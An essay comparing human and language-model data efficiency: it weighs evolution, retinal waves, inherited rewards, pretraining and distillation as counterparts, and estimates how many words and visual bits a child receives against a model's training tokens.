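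Some inherited rules are so narrow that they hardly seem to count as learning. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive with each fight it wins. Experience changes the circuit, but the circuit may have only one adjustable number, which works rather like a tally. A brain can contain many such rules alongside a general one, but only the general rule would be much use for learning to program.

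### Training data from before birth

Some training begins before an animal can see. In many mammals, waves of activity sweep across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the eyes open and before the retina can respond to images. The waves pass into the brain and help to organise its visual connections, which develop abnormally when researchers block or alter the waves.

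The waves can resemble what an animal will later see. Michael Crair's laboratory at Yale reported in 2021 that retinal waves in mouse pups tend to travel in the same direction that a scene would flow past a mouse running forward. Disrupting the waves interfered with the pups' later sensitivity to the direction of motion. An engineer could do something similar by training a network on moving patterns drawn by a short program before showing it any real video.

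This is training if training means that data change a system's adjustable parts, because the activity changes the connections. But the animal's own body produces the data under the direction of its genes. Any information in the waves about how scenes move must therefore come from selection on the animal's ancestors, since the pup has not yet seen anything move.

The waves are part of the pup's training if we are counting how often its connections change, but they add nothing to its data about the outside world. When we are measuring that data, the waves are part of the pup's inheritance, even though they take the form of a training set. They also explain how an animal could have useful visual circuits when its eyes open, even without a gene for each connection. Byrnes allows for this kind of early learning when he notes that a newborn's brain may already have been learning in the womb.

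A fetus that hears its mother speak also learns before birth, but this case is different because her voice carries information about a particular language, which the genes couldn't have supplied. The speech it hears belongs in the child's data, so a strict count of that data would start some weeks before birth.

### Rewards that direct learning

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks evolution's most neglected contribution is what it trains the brain to do. Modern AI systems usually have a simple loss function, such as the error in predicting the next token. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have given different parts of the brain many different loss functions that turn on at different ages, which together would form something like a curriculum.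 He called this a "personal hunch" and said evolution may have changed the architecture too.

Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in the magazine Asterisk, builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inherited and provides goals and rewards. These rewards can't simply be survival and offspring, because those results usually come too late for an animal to learn from them. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for food and warmth, but also for play and exploration.

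A simple reward can teach a surprising amount if it arrives at the right time. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one thing making another move. The thing that moves an object is often a hand, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognize hands without an inborn picture of one. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so once the infant can find hands and faces, it can begin to work out where people are looking, which helps it attend to the same things as its parents.

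Inherited rewards for more abstract things are harder to explain. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no gene can identify the neurons that will represent "scientist" in a particular person's brain. According to Marblestone, Byrnes's answer depends on prediction. For example, the steering subsystem may make a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. A separate group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from cortical activity at the time. If the neurons for "spider" were active just before several flinches, their connections to the predictor grow stronger. Eventually, hearing that there is a spider on your back can trigger fear, even though the inherited circuit contains no representation of spiders.

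Birds provide some evidence for rewards of this kind. A young songbird memorises the song of an older one and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its neurons release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, depending on whether a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The bird therefore has to compute the reward from a song it has learned, rather than simply responding to something in the outside world.

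Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if much of the brain's evolved detail were in the steering subsystem. The finding doesn't show that the detail makes learning more efficient, since these regions also control breathing and body temperature. Marblestone admits that the theory is far from validated.

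Rewards are mostly biases in the broad sense. Hunger changes which facts an animal tries to find out, but it doesn't make any hypothesis about the world more plausible. A baby that enjoys voices and faces will gather a lot of useful data about language. In the earlier example of twenty binary digits, a learner that could choose which digit to look at needed 20 observations instead of 72, but it needed some kind of goal to choose well.

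Knoche's point that these drives took a great deal of evolution to produce doesn't count against Marblestone's claim about why children learn quickly once they have them. It matters more to somebody who wants to build a machine with similar drives, since even a short reward function may take a long search to find. Some drives are easier to reinvent, and curiosity is probably among the easiest to write down. Engineers have given game-playing programs a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score in all 57 games of a widely used set. Even so, Agent57 needed the equivalent of years of continuous play.

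Byrnes seems to expect less from rewards than Marblestone's use of his work suggests. He writes that knowing the details of the brain's learning algorithms would help a lot in making AI powerful but very little in making it safe. He studies the steering subsystem mainly because it determines what a brain tries to do. He and Marblestone could agree about how the brain is divided and still disagree about which part explains how efficiently a child learns.

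### How selection can favour good learners

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates the Baldwin effect, in which learning can guide selection even though parents don't pass on what they have learned.

Their imaginary organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. It gains an advantage only if every connection is right, so 19 correct connections are worth no more than none. Each connection has one gene, which comes in three versions. A 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a question mark makes it a switch that the organism can set. The organism learns by trying random combinations of switch settings and stops if it finds the right one.

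Hinton and Nowlan used a population of 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials in its lifetime. On average, half of the genes started as question marks, and the rest were equally likely to be 1 or 0. An organism born with the right network was 20 times as likely to be picked as a parent as one that never found it, and organisms that found it sooner were more likely to be picked.

Without learning, evolution would have had to find one combination in 2^20, or about a million, with nothing to indicate when it was getting close. Hinton and Nowlan never saw it succeed. With learning, an organism that has ten correct genes and ten switches needs to find one combination in 1,024, and has about a 62% chance of doing so within its 1,000 trials. Its children inherit the genes with the switches still unset, not the settings it found. Correct genes still become more common, because they leave fewer switches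 to set and so make success faster and more likely.

Selection pressure fades before the genes specify every switch. An organism with three switches left to learn needs only eight trials on average, which reduces its chance of becoming a parent by less than 1%. Selection therefore only weakly favors genes that set the last few switches, and the population goes on learning them in every generation.

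The 20 connections resemble the 20 binary digits used earlier to illustrate a prior, but inheriting some of them shortens learning far more. Inheriting fifteen digits reduced the observations needed only fourfold, because each observation revealed one digit. Hinton and Nowlan's organism learns only whether the entire combination is right, so fifteen correct genes cut its average search from about a million trials to 32, a reduction of more than 30,000-fold. Inherited information may therefore help most where experience gives the least feedback. Language learning probably falls between these extremes, since a child who says something odd may get a puzzled look but no explanation of what was wrong.

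The simulation is limited as evidence about good learners because the right network is the same in every generation and the learning rule never gets better than random guessing. Organisms learn faster only because more of the answer is already in their genes. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme landscape, and they concede that the effect is of little interest if evolution can usually improve a network step by step without learning.

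Too much learning can slow evolution. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, combined selection with learning in networks that had to recognise patterns. The genes improved fastest when the networks did an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly when they did none or too much. One plausible reason is that if every network can learn the task perfectly, those with good genes perform no better than the rest, so selection wouldn't favour them.

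### Networks that evolved to learn

More recently, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) separated evolution from learning in networks with adjustable weights. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, they treated a network's starting weights as its genes. In every generation, they trained each network briefly by backpropagation and measured its performance. They then made the next generation by adding random noise to the starting weights of the best networks, not their trained weights. Selection could therefore favour starting weights that helped a network learn, but offspring did not directly inherit anything learned during a lifetime.

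One task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Ordinary training and ordinary selection both produced networks that balanced it for the maximum of 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the evolved network balanced it for about five steps before any further training, no better than an untrained network, which lasted about seven. Its choices between left and right still matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would explain.

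On the other task, a network had to learn facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", it should answer that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Again evolution didn't improve performance at the start, and the error stayed level or rose over 4,000 generations. When Midler and Pan Vazquez then trained the networks normally, those that hadn't evolved needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, while those that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

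The evolved networks also learned broad and fine distinctions at about the same time, whereas ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another.

The result shows that a starting state can look useless and still be very good for learning, so what a baby can do may be a poor guide to what it has inherited. But the gain in speed was measured on only one small task, learning facts about plants and animals. Both kinds of network were trained on the same complete set of facts, and the evolved ones needed fewer repetitions. The search also took far more training than it saved each later learner. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 training passes for each network, 4,000 generations take 40 million passes, while each later learner saves about 1,450.

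eLife published the paper in 2026 with two public reviews, before any revision. One reviewer thought it implausible that a genome could pass on a whole set of weights, because real DNA has limited capacity. The reviewer also asked how much of the benefit came from selection, and suggested a comparison with networks that alternate short periods of training with random noise. But the evolved networks never inherited trained weights, so that comparison would differ from the paper's method in more than one respect. Choosing parents at random would test the effect of selection more cleanly, but the paper has no such control.

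The reviewer also objected to using a single task. Real animals have to learn many things, so evolution should favour starting states that help with a range of them. This gap is important for the question of general learning, because Midler and Pan Vazquez tested their networks on the same task the networks had evolved for. The networks' advantage might be part of the solution to that task, inherited in a form that only later training can reveal.

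The other reviewer doubted that the method was new. Engineers already had ways to search for starting weights from which a network learns quickly, including some that use evolution for the outer loop. The reviewer thought Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had also inherited only their initial condition. The results may also depend heavily on the settings, because networks still could not do the task after the 100 training passes they got per generation, yet about 150 were enough in the final test. The reviewer suggested that evolution may have sped up learning by pushing apart the network's internal representations of all the items, making the problem easier for backpropagation.

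### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Philosophers have argued about innate structure since Plato and Aristotle. Nativists think that people are born with much of what they need to understand the world, while empiricists think they get most of it from experience. Empiricists can still accept that the mind has some innate structure. John Locke, whose 1689 book people associate with the slogan of the blank slate, denied only that we have innate ideas and principles. He took it for granted that we are born able to perceive, remember and compare.

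Modern empiricists also accept a lot of innate structure. They have to, because a learner with no bias can't generalise. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, who defends an empiricist approach to AI, allows for inborn faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, provided they work in much the same way on any subject. Robert Long, writing about AI, likewise takes the dispute between nativists and empiricists to be about how much of the innate structure is domain-specific, meaning suited to one subject such as faces, numbers or grammar.

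Chomsky's theory that children are born with principles of grammar is nativist in this sense. An empiricist can accept a general preference for simple explanations. The rats that associated their sickness with food are better evidence for nativism, because their learning rule treats food differently from light and noise.

Byrnes believes that the cortex learns from scratch, so he names evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who believe in inborn modules for particular kinds of thought, among his opponents. But he also thinks that evolved drives and reflexes have a large influence on behaviour, and many of these are as domain-specific as the modules he rejects. On his view, children could be born with a special interest in human voices and still have to learn everything they know about language with a general learning rule.

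Either kind of inheritance could produce children's fast language learning, so it can't show which kind they have. As with the binary digits, an unfamiliar task is a better test, since an inherited bias for grammar would help little with driving or algebra. This is why the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever emphasizes skills that are too recent for natural selection to have prepared us for them.

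## What plays the part of evolution in a model

A language model has no ancestors, so anyone who counts evolution as part of a person's training has to decide what the model's equivalent is. One candidate is the model's pretraining. Another is the research of the engineers who designed it. It could also be human evolution, since evolved brains produced the text the model is trained on. The choice determines which of the model's data should be compared with a person's 200 million words.

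| What plays evolution's part | What plays the lifetime's part | What to compare with a person's 200 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learning in context, and perhaps fine-tuning | Only what the model receives after pretraining |
| Engineers' research | Pretraining and everything after it | All 33 trillion tokens |
| Human evolution, by way of text | Pretraining and everything after it | All 33 trillion tokens, with evolution behind both learners |

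### Pretraining as evolution

In an interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, and Karpathy doesn't think it learned to do so from rewards. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet text, which gives it enough built-in ability to make reinforcement learning worthwhile.

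In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without pretraining it first. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. In a post that MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy calls this the "cold start problem" and describes pretraining as one candidate solution. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms had the same difficulty, and inherited genes helped them for the same reason that pretraining helps agents.

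Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, takes the comparison further by matching gradient descent, the method of repeatedly adjusting weights in whatever direction lowers the error, to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. Gradient descent and evolution are both slow, and both compress a vast amount of experience into a lasting form, as weights or DNA. Both can also lose old abilities while gaining new ones. One of Buckman's readers gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater after leaving the sea. In-context learning resembles human learning because a trained model, like a person, can pick up a new skill from a short explanation.

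In a 2021 essay, the blogger gibipara92 responds to a common complaint about neural networks, that a two-year-old nephew can recognise any dog after seeing two, while a network needs thousands. gibipara92 mainly argues that evolution and gradient descent work very differently but both turn a lot of experience into an efficient learner, so a fair comparison starts after pretraining. The essay also claims that the nephew has seen millions of dogs through the eyes of his ancestors, which is an overstatement, because he did not inherit what they learned about particular dogs.

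An experiment with straight lines, which Karpathy mentions, shows the mapping most clearly. Researchers train a network on many small problems. In each one, the network receives a few points from a different line and must predict the line's height somewhere else. Training changes the weights from problem to problem, and this is the outer loop. The researchers then freeze the weights and give the network points from a new line. It still predicts well using only the points in its input, and this is the inner loop. Two exact points determine a line, so the inner loop can be extremely data-efficient, however many lines the outer loop used.

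On this view, the trillions of tokens are evidence about the outer loop, not about how well the finished model learns. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts Patel's ratio but objects that it measures "the wrong loop".

Context is too small to hold a lifetime of experience, though. Some models accept about a million tokens, or around 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person goes through that many in a little over three weeks. The model also loses everything it worked out when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it. Karpathy himself compares the context to a person's working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. That makes pretraining resemble years of reading within one life, which doesn't fit easily with his other comparison.

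Patel gave Karpathy figures comparing storage in a model's weights with storage in its context. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. In context, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure memory use rather than learning, since most of those kilobytes may be redundant. Still, training seems similar to evolution in that it is slow and keeps very little of each experience.

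Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as a slow outer process that trains and constrains a fast inner one. The outer process needs a lot of data but responds to outcomes that matter, such as death or bankruptcy, while the inner one learns quickly but can be wrong. Pretraining fits this description only partly, because its outer signal is the error in predicting text, and a model can lower that error by learning to reproduce a common mistake.

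### Does pretraining supply knowledge or a way of learning?

Patel's main objection to Karpathy was that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. A genome is too small to hold an encyclopedia, while a pretrained model can recite much of one.

Karpathy replied that pretraining does both. As the network learns to predict text, it picks up facts, but it also develops internal procedures for continuing patterns and solving problems. He thinks the facts may even hold models back, because models rely on them and then struggle with anything unlike the internet. He wants researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures for thinking, which he calls a "cognitive core". The network trained on straight lines shows that this is possible in principle, because it carries a method from one problem to the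 next rather than a stored set of lines.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect a model's existing knowledge to compete with its ability to learn in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). A model that has to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz could learn the contents as it reads, or it could already know them. The more it already knows, the less pressure training puts on it to become a good learner. This problem didn't arise in evolution because the genome can carry so little information that a brain has to learn nearly everything after birth.

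Some of this pressure remains in pretraining, however. A model can't get the name of the detective from stored knowledge if it hasn't been trained on the novel, but it can use the name from page one to help predict page two. Training on ordinary text therefore rewards some learning in context as well as stored knowledge, though nobody knows in what proportion.

This makes a fair count difficult. If Karpathy is right, the same tokens served as both evolution and childhood, and we can't divide the 33 trillion between them. If we start counting after pretraining, we leave out the data that taught the model French vocabulary, even though a child has to learn every word. But if we include pretraining, we also count the data the model needed to discover how to learn at all, an ability children inherit.

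In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reject the word "learning" for pretraining and regard it as evolution at high speed. They claim that models go through more generations of selection than have occurred in the history of life. That can't be right, even if each update counts as a generation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 100,000 updates (about 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million), which is less than half the number of human generations since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Pretraining also usually involves only one network, so there is no population to select from.

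Their prediction is more useful than their arithmetic. If pretraining does what evolution did for us, a pretrained model should learn a language that was missing from its data from relatively few examples, as a child would. It should also have trouble with invented languages that break the rules common to human ones. There is some evidence on the first half. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people in New Guinea speak. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But that person was an adult who already knew at least one language, and Buckman's mapping requires a pretrained model to match a newborn.

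Buckman concedes that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby. He suggests that this is perhaps because we are packing more into the weights than biology packed into the genome. A reader replied that the size of the weights means little, because engineers use densely connected layers for convenience and the working core is probably much smaller. The reader answered the point about size but did not explain why a model starts out so much more capable than a baby.

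In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever granted some similarity to each and said that pretraining is an attempt to do the work of both. But he added that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, yet somehow knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

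Sutskever also thinks evolution may have supplied something that pretraining doesn't. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever guesses that emotions tell people how well they are doing before the final result is in, and that evolution built them in. He thinks a model might get the equivalent from text, but he isn't sure. At present, much of a model's feedback on how well it is doing comes from the people who build it.

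### The engineers' search

gibipara92's essay also describes the mapping that it argues against. Researchers have gone from the Perceptron of the 1950s to AlexNet in 2012 and ResNets in 2015, keeping whatever worked better at recognising images. Their successive designs play the part of evolution, and the training of any one network plays the part of a lifetime.

Byrnes defends an analogy in which the human genome corresponds to the source code for training a model, a person's learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained model. In this analogy, evolution has no automated counterpart because engineers do its job.

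Byrnes argues that automated search suits programs that run quickly but are very complicated. A program that recognises trucks runs in a fraction of a second, yet no one could write down all the information it needs about how trucks look. Learning algorithms can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but they rest on a few simple ideas, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again. If each trial took months, a search would get through only a few dozen. He thinks that would yield a few dozen bits of information, which is enough to adjust some settings in a design but not to invent one.

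Source code is compact. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that can train a copy of the early language model GPT-2, has two main files of about 300 lines each, totaling roughly 30 kilobytes. The conserved part of the human genome holds perhaps 80 megabytes. This comparison makes the code look more compact than it is, because those files rely on enormous software libraries, just as DNA relies on the cell that reads it.

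In 2021 Byrnes could say that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, but this is no longer quite true. In October 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that an automated search across a population of game-playing agents had discovered a reinforcement-learning rule that beat those designed by people on a standard set of Atari games. People still designed the search and the networks.

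GPT-3 was already an awkward case for Byrnes, because nobody designed its ability to learn in context. He acknowledges this but argues that the ability is limited, since GPT-3 could hold only so much in its context and needed further training to keep expanding its knowledge. In people, the same learning goes on whether they are studying a subject or using it to solve a problem. He concedes that if future models learn in context without limit, the comparison with evolution may turn out to be reasonable.

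The engineers' search for good designs also used data, which the count of 33 trillion tokens doesn't include. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a network design that a program had found by training 12,800 different networks on the same collection of small photographs. Anyone who trains a new network with the winning design today counts only the images that the new network sees. Most of the search for good designs has been less systematic, with thousands of researchers trying ideas over several decades and abandoning most of them.

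If we are comparing how well each learner uses its data, it is fair to leave out both evolution and the engineers' search. If we are comparing what it took to produce each learner, it is inconsistent to count evolution for the person but not the search that found the model's architecture. But there is no obvious way to convert between an abandoned experiment and an animal's death, so I don't expect this second comparison to give a single ratio.

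The search may not have improved data efficiency much in recent years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold. Efficiency here mostly concerns computation, so the saving in data could be even smaller. If that is about right, the engineers' contribution is still far smaller than whatever evolution contributed to children's learning.

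How much engineers should build in is a separate question. In *where the bitter lesson ends*, geohot (2024) argues that a car meant to drive like a person should learn about traffic cones from data, not have them written into its code, because human DNA contains nothing about them. He then asks why it's acceptable to write in by hand the things that DNA does contain, since evolution was itself a search. Grimmer makes the same complaint about the optimiser, which engineers write by hand just as an earlier generation wrote grammar rules. He proposes a contest that would at least put the outer loop's data on record. Entrants could use any amount of data in that loop, as long as the resulting learner picks up an unfamiliar language from about as much speech as a child hears.

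### Charging the developer

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet offers a way to separate the skill a system learned from the skill its developer built in. A chess program made entirely of rules from grandmasters can play well without having learned anything. Chollet argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, a developer can get a system to any level of skill, so skill alone shows little about how well the system learns. He therefore looks at how the system handles situations that neither it nor its developer has met before.

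Leaving out some weights and averages, his measure has this form:

learning efficiency ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Here, priors are the task-relevant information a system already contains, and experience is the relevant information it takes in. In the example with twenty binary digits, the denominator is 0 + 20 for the learner that inherits nothing and 15 + 5 for the one that inherits fifteen digits. Both sums are 20, so the learners tie, as they should, since they follow the same learning rule. A learner that wastes most of each observation scores lower because it has to take in more to reach the same answer.

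Chollet's measure counts a learner's starting state against it, but not the resources used in the search that produced that state. It therefore ignores the 12,799 networks that lost in Zoph and Le's search, as well as our ancestors' relatives whose lines died out. It measures how well a learner learns, as Chollet intended. But nobody can calculate it for a brain or a language model, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Chollet instead designed puzzles for which people and machines should need the same few priors.

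### Evolved brains in the training text

Sutskever describes pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Whoever wrote "The cup fell off the table and broke" had already separated the cup from the table, picked out the two moments that mattered and put them in order. A camera pointed at the same scene records only changing patches of colour. A model trained on the sentence gets the objects and events already identified and ordered.

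Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe text as the environment in which a model evolves. Unlike a fish's or an ape's environment, it already consists of language. Models may also acquire motives from text. In his notes on Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Glenn Lockwood quotes Amodei's view that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from human writing.

If an earlier process counts as part of a learner's training when the learner retains information from it, human evolution seems to count as part of the model's training. This would weaken the argument that evolution excuses the model's need for so much data, because the model would have had the benefit of evolution as well as 33 trillion tokens.

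A model doesn't go through human evolution by reading what people wrote, just as a physics student doesn't go through Newton's lifetime by learning his results. The count of the model's training data already includes the tokens it read. Adding the evolution of the people who wrote them would count each sentence twice, once because the model read it and again because it was worth reading.

Text also leaves out most of what evolution gave us. It contains the conclusions that human brains reached, but not the machinery that let them do so from so little data. A model can therefore learn the difference between a cup and a table without acquiring an infant's way of learning it. Writers tend to leave out what every reader knows, such as the fact that a cup doesn't pass through the table it stands on.

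Evolution's influence on language may even help children more than it helps models. The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages have adapted to the brain, because forms that children find hard to learn tend to die out. gibipara92 makes a similar point about smartphones, which our ancestors never saw but which people designed for human hands and eyes. Children learn language with the biases that shaped it, which gives them an advantage over a network that has different biases and learns from the same sentences.

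DeepMind trained its first AlphaGo partly on the games of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, did without this human inheritance. It started from random weights and the rules of Go, and learned only by playing itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Human games were therefore helpful but not necessary, at least where a program can play without limit and the rules decide who won. But AlphaGo Zero had played about a hundred times as many games as Lee had in his life, so it still learned less efficiently than a person.

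Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to take the same approach in general. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed describe their plan for agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Human evolution would influence such an agent much less through its data, though it would still have shaped the brains of the agent's designers.

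### Learning from a teacher's output

In machine learning, the closest parallel to training on human text is distillation, in which engineers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method in 2015. Given a handwritten 2, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.95 to "2", 0.03 to "3" and a little to each of the other digits. The student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities, not just the right answer, so it also learns which 2s look a bit like 3s.

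In one experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits. In another experiment, a speech recogniser trained on a full dataset classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. When trained on only 3% of the data, it classified 44.5% correctly with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's probabilities.

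That student used about a thirtieth of the data without any improvement in its learning algorithm, because the teacher's knowledge had made each example more informative. As with the model fine-tuned on 1,000 legal contracts, the small figure covers only the student's own data. Producing the student also required the full dataset that trained the teacher. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, distillation from ever better large models explains most of the improvement in small, cheap ones, so the teacher's data matters beyond old experiments.

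Human writers play roughly the same role for a language model as a teacher model plays for its student. They provide much less information, because a page of text shows which word the writer chose but not how likely the alternatives were. They also don't share the student's design, which can affect what it learns. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. What a student picks up from its teacher's data therefore depends partly on how similar the two are, and a child is far more similar to the people around it than a network is. The speech a child hears from its parents also comes from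 evolved brains, and the child needs only 200 million words of it.

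## Human and model data under different ways of counting

Adding a child's senses and ancestry to the 200 million words requires a common unit, so the table uses bits. It compares a person with an open model from 2026 trained on a round 40 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek's 33 trillion. A token is about four characters long, and English carries roughly one bit of information per character beyond what can be predicted from the earlier text. A token therefore carries about 4 bits, and the whole training text about 1.6 × 10^14 bits. For simplicity, each word a person hears or reads counts as one token.

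| What counts | Person (bits) | Model (bits) | Who has more | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 8 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^14 | Model, 200,000 times | 200 million words by age 18; 40 trillion tokens |
| Words and sight | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^14 | Person, 15 times | Sight up to age 12; a million fibres per eye at 10 bits a second; the second eye adds a fifth; no images for the model |
| Words and the genome | 7.2 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^14 | Model, 22,000 times | Every letter of DNA counts as two useful bits |
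| Words and the genome, against the model's weights | 7.2 × 10^9 | 5.8 × 10^12 | Model, 800 times | 1.6 trillion weights that keep 3.6 bits each |
| Everything one line of ancestors saw (upper-bound illustration) | 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^14 | Person, about a billion times | A human retina's output, day and night, for 500 million years |

Between the first row and the last, the comparison shifts by a factor of more than 10^14, though nothing about either learner has changed.

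### How many words a child hears

Patel's 2,000 words an hour comes to about 960,000 a month, close to the soft upper bound of a million that the psychologist Frank draws from studies of children's speech environments. Frank's figure for children who hear very little is about 100,000 a month. By the age of 20, a person at the upper bound has heard about 200 million words, and one at the lower figure about 30 million. Reading adds perhaps 10 million words a year for someone who reads two or three books a week, so a very keen reader might reach a total of 400 million.

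Estimates from the whole-day recordings that Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017 fall between Frank's two bounds. Children under four heard a few million adult words a year. At 4 million a year, a child would hear 72 million words in eighteen years, though teenagers may not hear words at the same rate as toddlers. Patel's 200 million therefore looks high for speech alone but reasonable for someone who also reads.

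A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has 100,000 times as much data as the keen reader in Frank's range and 1.3 million times as much as the person who hears least. Patel's million-fold gap would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, given his own count of the words a person receives.

The people at the bottom of Frank's range matter more than the average because they show how little language a learner can manage with. Frank points out that even a child who hears far less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school. A person therefore needs fewer than two hundred million words for ordinary fluency. A model may likewise need fewer than 40 trillion tokens for it, since developers have had no reason to stop at the smallest sufficient amount of text.

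### What the eyes add

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images, has long argued that a child's real advantage is sight. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, he multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. This gave about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, 57 times the amount of text he assumed for training a language model. In his 2026 version, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child has seen about 10^14 bytes, roughly the same amount as all the text on the internet. LeCun's original multiplication gives this lower figure if each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten.

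One byte is much closer to what experiments have found. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Cells of each of the seven types they studied sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average. A guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres, which together carry roughly 875,000 bits a second. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, so it would carry about 9 million bits a second.

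The guinea pig retinas had been removed from the animal, but that doesn't seem to matter much. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice, compared with 6.2 in isolated retinas.

Knoche used Koch's rate to correct LeCun's estimate. He counted 10 bits a second for each of a million fibres and added only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. A child is awake for 200 million seconds before turning twelve, so the total is 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 15 times the model's text.

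Even the corrected figure probably overstates the child's data relative to the model's. Koch and colleagues added up the cells as if each sent independent information, but neighbouring cells partly repeat one another. The 4 bits per token also exclude what is predictable in the text, whereas the retina's total still includes predictable input, such as hours spent looking at the same ceiling.

The comparison also depends on where in the visual system we measure. According to *The restless brain*, about 10^10 bits a second arrive at the retina, 10^6 leave it, and only 10^4 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. Over the same 200 million seconds, the light arriving at the eye carries about 12,500 times as much information as the model's text. The signal leaving the eye carries about as much as the text, and the signal reaching the cortex carries about an eightieth as much.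 Nobody has shown which of these amounts, if any, determines how much a child learns.

Patel counts sensory data in tokens and gets a much smaller figure, tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. A hundred billion is about 260 tokens for every waking second, roughly what some of Google's Gemini models use to encode one frame of video. By that count, the model has still received 400 times as much data as the human. Patel and Knoche disagree mostly about how finely to describe a scene, since an encoder that turns each second of sight into 260 tokens discards nearly everything the optic nerve carries.

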